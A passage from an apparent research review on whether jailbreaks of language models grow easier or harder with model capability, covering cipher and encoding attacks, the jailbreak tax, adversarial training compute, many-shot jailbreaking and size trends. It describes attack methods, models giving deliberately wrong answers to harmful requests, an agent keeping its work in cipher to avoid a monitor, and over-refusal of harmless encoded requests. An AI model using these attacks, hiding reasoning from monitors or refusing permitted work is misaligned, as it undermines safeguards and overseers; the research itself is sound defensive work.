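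These curves use only 35 harmful requests, with up to six attempts at each. At a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about 17 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also ran a larger test with 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and human reviewers removed responses that an automatic judge had wrongly counted as successes. The first row of the table gives the success rates, and the last gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of 11 known encodings worked.

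| | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bijection learning | 82.1 | 78.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 | 59.1 |
| Attempts per request | 20 | 20 | 20 | 36 | 40 |
| Any known encoding | 39.7 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 28.1 |

In the larger test, success did not rise steadily with capability. It was highest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the three Claude models, but lower on Claude 3 Opus than on the weaker Haiku. It was also lower on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o-mini, despite slightly more attempts. If the requests are independent samples, chance could readily explain all of these differences except the one between Opus and Sonnet.

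On another set of 50 requests, the attack succeeded on 88% of requests for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4o, which again contradicts the claim. The Claude results on that set fit the claim better. The attack reached 94% on Opus with six attempts per request, 94% on Sonnet with nine, and 92% on Haiku with 21. These success rates are nearly equal, but the stronger Claude models may have taken less effort to break.

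The GPT comparison is also flawed because Huang and colleagues used equally difficult codes on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, although their theory implies that the stronger model's best code should be harder. They limited their larger searches for effective settings to the cheaper models to save money. GPT-4o's lower rate might come from a badly matched code, so the table doesn't refute the scaling claim, but it doesn't confirm it either. The main support for the claim is still the curves based on 35 requests.

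The known encodings produced clearer trends, in opposite directions. Success fell by almost half from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly doubled from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested how well models decode harmless text, and its results may help explain the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on three classical ciphers, so it probably resisted known encodings by refusing the requests, not because it couldn't read them. On two of those ciphers, GPT-4o scored about 0.95 and GPT-4o-mini about 0.65, so GPT-4o was probably more vulnerable to known encodings partly because it could read more of them.

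### Mismatched generalization or overload?

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to computational overload. To respond in a code, a model must translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all with limited computation. If translation uses too much of it, the model judges harm less well. In mismatched generalization, the problem is that safety training didn't cover the format, not that the model lacks computation.

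The two explanations lead to different predictions about the next generation of models. If overload is the cause, a model that reads today's codes easily should have computation to spare and should refuse harmful requests written in them. Harder codes that now produce nonsense would become the effective ones, so the peak would move but not necessarily get higher. If mismatched generalization is the cause, a code could keep working however easily models read it, until developers trained models to refuse requests written in it or refusals carried over from other formats. Under this explanation, new vulnerabilities would add to the old ones instead of replacing them.

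Handa and colleagues' results for GPT-4o suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain how often encoded requests get harmful responses. The model decoded every Base64 request and 98% of those in the made-up code, but it gave harmful responses to only 10% of the Base64 requests, compared with 40% of those in the made-up code. The researchers think OpenAI had included common encodings like Base64 in its safety training, which would fit mismatched generalization, but they had no access to the training data. When they added a second code, GPT-4o decoded slightly fewer requests but gave harmful responses to nearly twice as many. Overload could explain that increase, but so could the combined format being less familiar.

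Researchers have also tested overload with images. In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026), models refused fewer harmful requests when blurring or other damage made the text in an image hard to read. Refusal rates recovered when the models transcribed the text first and judged it in a separate step. The paper treats this as evidence of overload, but mismatched generalization predicts the same recovery, because a transcribed request is ordinary text, which safety training covers.

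Other results do not fit a simple version of the overload explanation. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that heavier task loads reduced refusals from 21.5% to 4.0% in a 14-billion-parameter model and from 29.2% to 0.6% in a 32-billion-parameter model. If larger models have more spare capacity, refusals should have fallen less in the larger one. It may instead have followed the demanding instructions more faithfully, which would make this a case of competing objectives.

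*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, using increasingly complex stacks of ciphers. With reasoning on, attack success peaked at a harder stack, as the overload explanation predicts, and the peak was higher. Reasoning may have helped the model resist the simplest ciphers, but it made attacks using any of the harder ones more successful. Under the overload explanation, extra computation should improve the model's judgement as well as its decoding. In this test, any improvement in judgement was too small to offset the improvement in decoding.

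Overload and mismatched generalization may both contribute to the success of these attacks. Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy models lose under complex ciphers shrinks only gradually as capability rises, so translation is still hard for newer models. A researcher could separate the two causes by training a model to refuse harmful requests in one of two equally hard codes. Both codes would still work as attacks if overload is the cause, but only the untrained code would if the cause is mismatched generalization.

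### Whether models refuse the harm or the code

When encoded attacks succeed less often on newer models than on older ones, the newer models may be refusing because of the request's format rather than its harmful content. High success rates don't have this ambiguity, because a model that gives a detailed harmful answer has failed to refuse.

Maskey and colleagues found signs that at least one model recognised harm in encoded text. They asked models to decrypt texts without acting on them. In one simple cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions. Giving credit for partial matches barely changed the score for harmful instructions, at 0.65, so the model usually either decoded them perfectly or produced nothing close, as it would if it had refused. The researchers count this as over-refusal because decrypting a sentence isn't harmful in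 itself, but it also means that the model distinguished harmful text from harmless text in the same cipher.

The pattern was weaker in GPT-4o, which decoded 90% of the harmless texts and 76% of the harmful ones in that cipher, and 86% of both in Morse code. The harmless texts also varied more in length and style than the harmful ones, so some of the difference may be unrelated to safety.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the harm gap in a September 2026 study, matched 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes and sent both sets to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main disguise replaced some letters with lookalike characters from another alphabet and placed the request inside a short message saying that the text was encoded. The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless requests each model refused, and the harm gap, which is the difference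 between the two rates in percentage points.

| Model | Plain: harmful | Plain: harmless | Plain: harm gap | Disguised: harmful | Disguised: harmless | Disguised: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

A benchmark that used only disguised harmful requests would score these four models almost the same, because they all refused between 91% and 99% of them. It would also suggest that the disguise made Mistral-7B safer, since that model refused only 38% of the harmful requests in plain text. But the models' refusal rates on harmless requests were very different. Qwen2.5-7B still mostly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly everything.

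Poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers tested decoding separately, all four models could read the disguised text in most cases. The models also decoded harmful and harmless requests about equally well, except Tülu-3-8B, which had a 10-point gap between the two.

To find out what the models were reacting to, Zhang and colleagues sent the same announcement that the request was encoded, but left the text itself unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, so for this model the announcement alone was enough to cause most of the refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 11% to 12% with the announcement, and reached 33% only when the letters were changed too.

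The results changed when the requests were disguised in a different style of lettering. Llama-3.1-8B no longer refused everything, but it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of only 18 points. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was 77 points, close to its gap in plain text. How well a model recognises harm in disguised requests therefore depends on both the model and the disguise, and testing a single encoding is not enough to measure it.

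The language model that judged the replies also counted them as refusals if they repeated the input or were irrelevant. Two other models checked a sample, and one put 49% of the judged refusals in those groups while the other put 63%, so many were probably failures to respond sensibly rather than decisions to decline. Excluding replies that repeated the input barely changed the harm gap for the lookalike disguise.

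Few studies of encoded attacks include this control. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven papers on attacks that transform a request and found only one, by Handa and colleagues, that reported how often models refused harmless requests in the same form. The paper on mathematical encodings, which three of the same researchers wrote, did not include the control. Its lower attack success rates for the GPT-5 family might therefore reflect better recognition of harm, a general tendency to refuse requests in that format, or both.

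The study's last experiment tested whether further training helps. Tülu 3's developers released versions of the model from three successive stages of post-training, all built on the same base model. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points under the lookalike disguise. Training therefore improved the model's recognition of plain and disguised harm by about the same amount, so the difference between them barely changed, from 35 points to 34.

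This result is evidence against the idea that safety training has no effect on unusual formats, at least in one small model. When requests were disguised, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. A test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement and made safety look slightly worse.

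## What a jailbroken model can still do

Putting a harmful request into code or another language can keep a model from refusing it but can also make the answer worse. One early study of translated requests reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and its supposed bomb-making instructions contained nothing a person could act on.

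The third factor, the chance of a useful answer, needs its own measurement because an attack that gets past refusal but ruins the answer does little harm. Some developers now grade jailbreaks partly on how useful the answers are. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has a separate score for how far the output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The score is lower if an expert has to sort the good outputs from the bad, and a jailbreak that scores zero on this measure gets the lowest severity rating regardless of its other features.

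### Empty jailbreaks

Souly and colleagues suspected in 2024 that jailbreaks themselves make models less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral retrained to remove its safety training, by giving it 313 harmful requests under each of 37 jailbreaks. Dolphin was willing to answer with or without a jailbreak, so differences in quality had to come from the jailbreaks. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless multiple-choice questions under the same jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that did most to stop safety-trained models from refusing tended to produce worse answers.

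The Dolphin result depends on the researchers' StrongREJECT scores. These agreed closely with human labelers' scores, but an answer can be specific and convincing and still be wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, applied StrongREJECT to 154 responses in which a model had deliberately given a false answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks.

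Wu and colleagues' own method splits a response into steps, checks each step against web searches, and checks that the steps are in a workable order. It still passed 42.2% of the false answers, though nobody confirmed that all of those answers were wrong. The researchers also rechecked responses that four public benchmarks had labeled as successful jailbreaks. Their method rejected 58 of 168 from three of the benchmarks and none of 77 from the fourth. One automated method's disagreement with earlier labels doesn't prove the labels wrong, but it suggests that published success rates often include answers that wouldn't work.

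### How to compute the tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used biology and mathematics questions with known answers, so they did not have to judge harmful answers. They made models refuse these questions, either by instruction or by extra training, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs. As a control, they reworded the same problems to be about things like unicorns, and kept only those that the model could solve in that form.

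The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy under jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak lowers a weak model's accuracy from 60% to 40% and a strong model's from 90% to 70%. Both lose 20 percentage points, but the jailbreak tax, which is the relative loss, is 33% for the weak model and 22% for the strong one. An attacker cares more about the remaining accuracy, 40% or 70%, which neither measure of loss shows.

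Nikolić and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced accuracy only a little. An attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, attacks of that kind got answers to over 99% of the problems, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Accuracy returned almost fully when the researchers directly undid the imposed refusals, so the refusals themselves did not cause the loss.

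Souly and colleagues had identified the same rewriting attack as one of the few that work. The two results are compatible if rewriting changes details of the question. Altering one condition of a mathematics problem changes its answer, but a general request for instructions can be paraphrased heavily and still ask for the same thing. StrongREJECT would not detect small errors anyway.

Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For most attacks, the jailbreak tax was about equally high across the three sizes, so they concluded that it is no lower for more capable models.

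### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 both normally and at maximum reasoning effort. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked real safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program and government red-teamers.

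Each model answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. The researchers asked in ten different ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, to imitate an attacker who has tuned the prompt. They did the same without a jailbreak. The table shows the published scores averaged over the five benchmarks. Accuracies are percentages, absolute losses are in percentage points, and each relative loss is the mean of the five benchmarks' relative losses.

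| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Absolute loss | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9 | 51.9 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6 | 68.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 68.8 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 83.6 | 76.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy under jailbreak nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. About half of that growth came from the stronger model's higher accuracy without a jailbreak, and about half from the jailbreak reducing its accuracy less. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. That comparison matters to an attacker choosing between jailbreaking a stronger model and using a weaker one that has no safeguards.

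CloningScenarios, a benchmark on multi-step laboratory procedures, accounts for two thirds of the absolute loss that remains in the bottom row. Judging by its scores, it appears to have only 33 questions. Haiku 4.5 fell from 57.6% to 39.7% on it, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Opus therefore had a larger absolute loss than Haiku (23.8 points versus 17.9) but a smaller relative loss (25% versus 31%). On the other four benchmarks, the mean relative loss was 33.6% for Haiku and 3.5% for Opus.

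Guessing hides some of the weaker models' losses, because a model that understands nothing still scores 25% on a test with four options per question. On WMDP Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%. That is a relative loss of 33%, or 47% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning only from 2% to 3%, so the real trend on this test is probably steeper than the published one.

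### Failing to read and failing to think

Much of the drop in weaker models' accuracy under jailbreaks seems to come from failing to decode the question. Zhu and colleagues reviewed transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found that successful decoding correlated with accuracy at r = 0.793. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but reduced every stronger model's accuracy by less than 10% on average.

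The tax in this study reflects more than the third factor. Zhu and colleagues counted every question, so a model's score fell when it failed to decode a question or refused it, just as it did for a wrong answer. Nikolić and colleagues excluded refusals. Multiplying the three factors together with this tax as the third would count failures of comprehension twice, once in the first factor and again in the tax.

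Stronger models can read most of the ciphers, and how much accuracy they lose depends more on how much reasoning the question needs. Zhu and colleagues estimated each benchmark's reasoning demand by comparing each model's scores with and without room to reason. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond and only 1 point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. For Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models, ranking the benchmarks by reasoning demand gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy loss (rank correlation 0.90). For Haiku 4.5, which lost a lot of accuracy on every benchmark, the correlation was only 0.30.

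Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because the correlation rests on only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. They suggest overload as a possible cause, the explanation Huang and colleagues gave for bijection learning. In support, jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Zhu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately.

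### What harmless multiple-choice questions leave out

The benchmarks stand in for harmful requests, so the results could overstate or understate how much ability a jailbroken model retains on real ones. The models saw the answer options in plain text even when the question was in cipher. Someone asking for a procedure could not provide such hints, so models may retain less ability on real requests. Because the questions were harmless, the results also cannot show whether stronger models refuse harmful requests less often.

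Testing a jailbroken model on harmless questions would also fail to show whether it sabotages its harmful answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, and that more capable models do this more skillfully. After a jailbreak, such a model could still answer biology questions accurately but give wrong answers about weapons. This behavior varied unpredictably even within model families, so it is a poor safeguard.

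Longer tasks may be harder to complete under a jailbreak. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved using tools and delegating to other agents. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. It lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. By comparison, Opus 4.6 lost 8–15% on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

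Part of this performance loss came from the need to hide. Left alone, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain English, which a monitor could easily catch. The researchers made it try to keep its work in cipher, but it complied in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Perfect concealment might reduce performance by more than 40%, while an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks better to agents might lose less. The experiment tested only one model, so we can't tell whether the performance loss for agents shrinks as capability rises.

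### Does the trend hold outside Claude?

All the models in the main comparison come from one developer. Zhu and colleagues expect the same trend in other model families, but no one appears to have published a replication on another developer's models. The closest comparison is still Nikolić and colleagues' work on Llama, in which they found no such trend.

The two studies may disagree because they cover different ranges of ability. The largest Llama model scored 82.8% on WMDP biology questions without a jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model in the later study. The jailbreak tax might start to fall only above that level. The studies also used different attacks. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which a more capable model can decode completely. If a second model rewrites a question and loses a detail, even a more capable target can't recover it.

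Other results on the tax are too narrow to settle the matter:

- *Prompt jailbreaks:* In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), one jailbreak did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, and even raised it slightly. That model is older than any in Zhu and colleagues' study, so a low tax doesn't require a very recent model if the attack is a gentle one.
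- *Changes to the weights:* *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) studied small Qwen and Llama models after further training or editing had removed their refusals. Reinforcement learning left the Qwen model's abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning did the most damage to the Llama model. People who can modify a model's weights may thus avoid most of the tax, but this says little about prompts.
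- *Long encoded tasks:* Swayne (2026), in *Relay-Bench*, gave three leading models 30 harmless problems that each chained several tasks together. Of the seven longest, four of which were encoded, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one each and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none. Opus 4.7 refused all four encoded problems, so its score partly reflects over-refusal, and there were no unencoded versions to show how much the encoding cost the other two.

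Zhu and colleagues' practical advice depends more on the exceptions to the trend than on the trend itself. The strongest attack they tested, which also evaded Anthropic's deployed filters, barely reduced accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They recommend that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, not assume that jailbreaks make a model less capable. A developer who wants to claim such a loss should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. This advice would hold even if the loss did not shrink with capability in other model families, because an attacker can choose the working jailbreak that reduces the model's capability least.

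## Comparing small and large models of one family

The Claude models in Zhu and colleagues' study differed in age and training as well as capability, so we can't tell from the results what capability alone contributed. A cleaner comparison uses models that one developer released together in several sizes, because they share a design and most of their training data, and the developer usually trains them in much the same way.

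Small and large models of one family still differ in more than size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion. Small models may also fail to understand the task, so one that gets a question wrong under attack might have got it wrong without the attack. Howe and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only examples the model handled correctly before the attack.

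### Size without safety training

Most of the researchers' experiments use Pythia, a family of ten research models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a label. The resulting classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the originals have 14 million to 12 billion). They did the same with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

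The Pythia models learned six tasks, and the Qwen2.5 models learned the first four:

- recognising spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- saying which of two words is longer

None of these tasks involves refusing, so an attack succeeds if it makes the model mislabel an input it had labeled correctly. That makes success easy to judge. Even the smallest Pythia model was 98% accurate on spam before any attack.

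All three attacks add a short string of text to the input. The simplest tries random strings until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) improves a string step by step, using the model's internal calculations to find promising changes. BEAST builds a string piece by piece and keeps the most promising versions.

Larger Pythia models were often harder to attack, but not on every task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task, and on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

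Howe and colleagues also gave harmful questions to the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had been through safety training. The larger models were steadily more robust to attack. Before the attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the questions and the largest refused 98%. The results counted only the questions each model had refused at this stage. This should have made the smallest model look more robust than it was, because it was judged only on the questions it was most ready to refuse. The researchers attribute the trend to safety training, which they think larger models learn from more efficiently.

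### Training models against attacks

They tested that idea with adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, trains it to give the right answers to the attacked inputs, and repeats the process. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more computation to run and train the model, and the total computation was higher. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% was roughly proportional to *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters. By this estimate, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation for its defence (between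 2.6 and 6 times, given the uncertainty in the exponent). Pretraining a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times as much computation, so the defence takes up a smaller share of the total.

Adversarial training also gives some evidence on how far a learned defence carries over to new attacks. Larger models trained against strings at the end of the input also resisted most attacks that placed the string slightly earlier, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings placed at the very beginning. This partly supports the hope that capable models will apply their safety training more widely, but only for classifiers and for a small change in the attack.

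Size didn't help with every kind of transfer. Training against random strings gave small models some protection against GCG, reducing its success rate from above 95% to below 75%, but protected large ones less. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) later found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others, and that combining several kinds works better. That paper studied models that rank or score text and did not focus on size.

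### When both sides spend more

Developers can spend more on adversarial training, but attackers can also spend more on finding a string that works. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. When they plotted the two quantities on logarithmic scales, the results for each model roughly followed a straight line. Such a line corresponds to the formula:

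attack computation needed = *k* × (defence computation)^*s*

The exponent *s* is the slope of the line. If *s* is 1, doubling the defence computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. In these experiments, *s* was below 1 for every model size.

Suppose, for illustration, that the slope is 0.5. If the developer doubles its computation, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their computation has about 40% more than they need, so their success rate rises. After ten doublings, the developer uses 1,024 times its original computation, while the attacker needs only 32 times theirs.

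This advantage shrank as models grew. Larger models had higher lines on the graph, which correspond to a larger *k* in the formula, so the same amount of defence compute forces the attacker to use more. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and the slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

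The comparison also leaves out some features of real attacks. It compares the compute needed to attack a single input with the compute needed to train a model once, although that training protects the model on every input. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, however, can reuse it with almost no additional compute. GCG also needs access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

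### Chat models with safety training

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic chat models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. In the study, 324 crowdworkers tried to make the models say harmful things in conversation. The models came in four versions: a plain one, one prompted to be harmless, one that chose the least harmful of 16 draft replies, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

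Across 38,961 attempts, only the version trained with reinforcement learning became clearly harder to attack as model size increased. The other three showed no trend with size. This fits the idea that size helps when developers combine it with safety training. But the result depends on harmlessness scores from a preference model, a model trained to predict which replies people find less harmful, and the reinforcement learning had directly rewarded high scores from that kind of model. Each chat model also learned from a preference model of its own size, so larger chat models learned from larger preference models. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any version.

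In a much newer comparison, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) found a steep trend. Pal sent each model 400 harmful requests in plain form, then sent them again inside published jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded. The last column gives the factor by which the jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate).

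| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak prompt | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 11.8 | 70.8 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.8 | 51.2 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1.8 | 12.6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.0 | 65.6 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10.6 | 53.8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 3.4 | 17.4 | 6 |

The largest models were far safer under jailbreak, but they were also safer with plain requests. Jailbreak prompts multiplied the odds that a harmful request would succeed by a somewhat smaller factor for the largest models, and even that difference could be due to the judge's errors. Pal calculates that the average difference between small and large models nearly disappears if the judge misses 10% of real successes and counts 1% of failures as successes. Larger models seem to refuse more harmful requests of every kind, with little sign here that they are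 especially good at resisting jailbreaks.

Other differences between the models could account for part of the trend. Pal ran compressed versions of the models below 8 billion parameters on a local machine and ran the larger ones through online services with different settings. The Llama models also come from two generations. The judge agreed with a human checker less often on the small models, and 31% of the smallest Qwen model's replies were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. But when Pal subtracted all these unclear replies from the success rates, most small models still averaged about 40% and the large ones about 16%.

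Repeated attempts can hide much of the benefit of using a larger model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker ten attempts per request against Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Using jailbreak templates from Wei and colleagues (2023), the attacker succeeded on 99% of requests for the smallest model and 94% for the largest. When a second language model rewrote the requests, the rates were 99% and 97%. Only GCG was much less effective against the largest model than the smallest, with a success rate of 73% compared with 99%.

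These results are compatible with Pal's. Even at the 12.6% success rate that Pal measured for the 72-billion-parameter model, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 74% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a large difference between models in single-attempt success can still become small when an attacker tries repeatedly.

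Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on half the requests. With GCG, attacking the 7-billion-parameter model took 20 times as much as attacking the smallest one. Most of this increase comes from running a model 14 times as large, since GCG runs its target many times at each step. With the templates, attacking the larger model took only 2.8 times as much. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested 12 families and found that larger models generally took more rounds of attack to break, though every model eventually failed.

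### Many-shot jailbreaking

Some attacks become more effective as models grow. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any further training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that the attack became predictably stronger as the number of examples, *n*, increased:

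average negative log-probability of the harmful reply = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. *C* reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, *α* reflects how fast it learns from the examples, and *K* is the level below which the left side cannot fall, however many examples are added. Among five model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, the larger models tended to have a higher *α* and needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success.

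The formula also helps explain why ordinary safety training gave limited protection. It raised *C*, the model's initial resistance, but did not reduce *α*, the speed at which the model learns from the examples. Training models specifically to resist this attack had the same result. Ignoring *K*, doubling *C* multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1/*α*), so the same increase in *C* protects a faster learner less. To use invented values, the attacker would need 16 times as many examples if *α* were 0.25, but only four times as many if it were 0.5.

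Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), suggests that larger models are more vulnerable because they tend to be better at in-context learning. In support, Anil and colleagues found that learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of curve as the jailbreak. If the same mechanism produces both, developers may struggle to remove the weakness without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

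Developers can still defend against the attack in other ways. In one test, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, although the researchers had not yet measured how the warnings affected ordinary use. The models in the study are also long out of date. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed the relationship between the number of examples and the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, but the trend with size can't be confirmed from a single model.

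In-context learning may not be the whole explanation. Howe and colleagues point out that long prompts might weaken refusals whatever they contain. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) supports this, finding that models refused far less often as prompts grew longer, even when all the added text was harmless. If so, enabling models to process longer text could create a weakness at any model size.

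### When size helps

Larger models of one family tend to be harder to jailbreak if their developer has trained them to refuse and the attack doesn't rely on an ability that improves with size. A GCG string doesn't rely on such an ability, because the model doesn't have to understand it. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, and many ciphers rely on its ability to decode text. Both abilities improve with size.

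The first condition may explain why, in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was more vulnerable than smaller models when defences were weak. The paper suggests that the larger model was better at following the attacker's instructions. But Pal found the 3-billion-parameter version somewhat safer than the 1-billion one, so the evidence on these two models conflicts.

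Other results don't fit the pattern well. According to Pal, the 2024 study that introduced HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that training data and methods matter more. Pal also cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek in which GCG's success rate rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. In *JailBound* (2026), mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three families, at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma.

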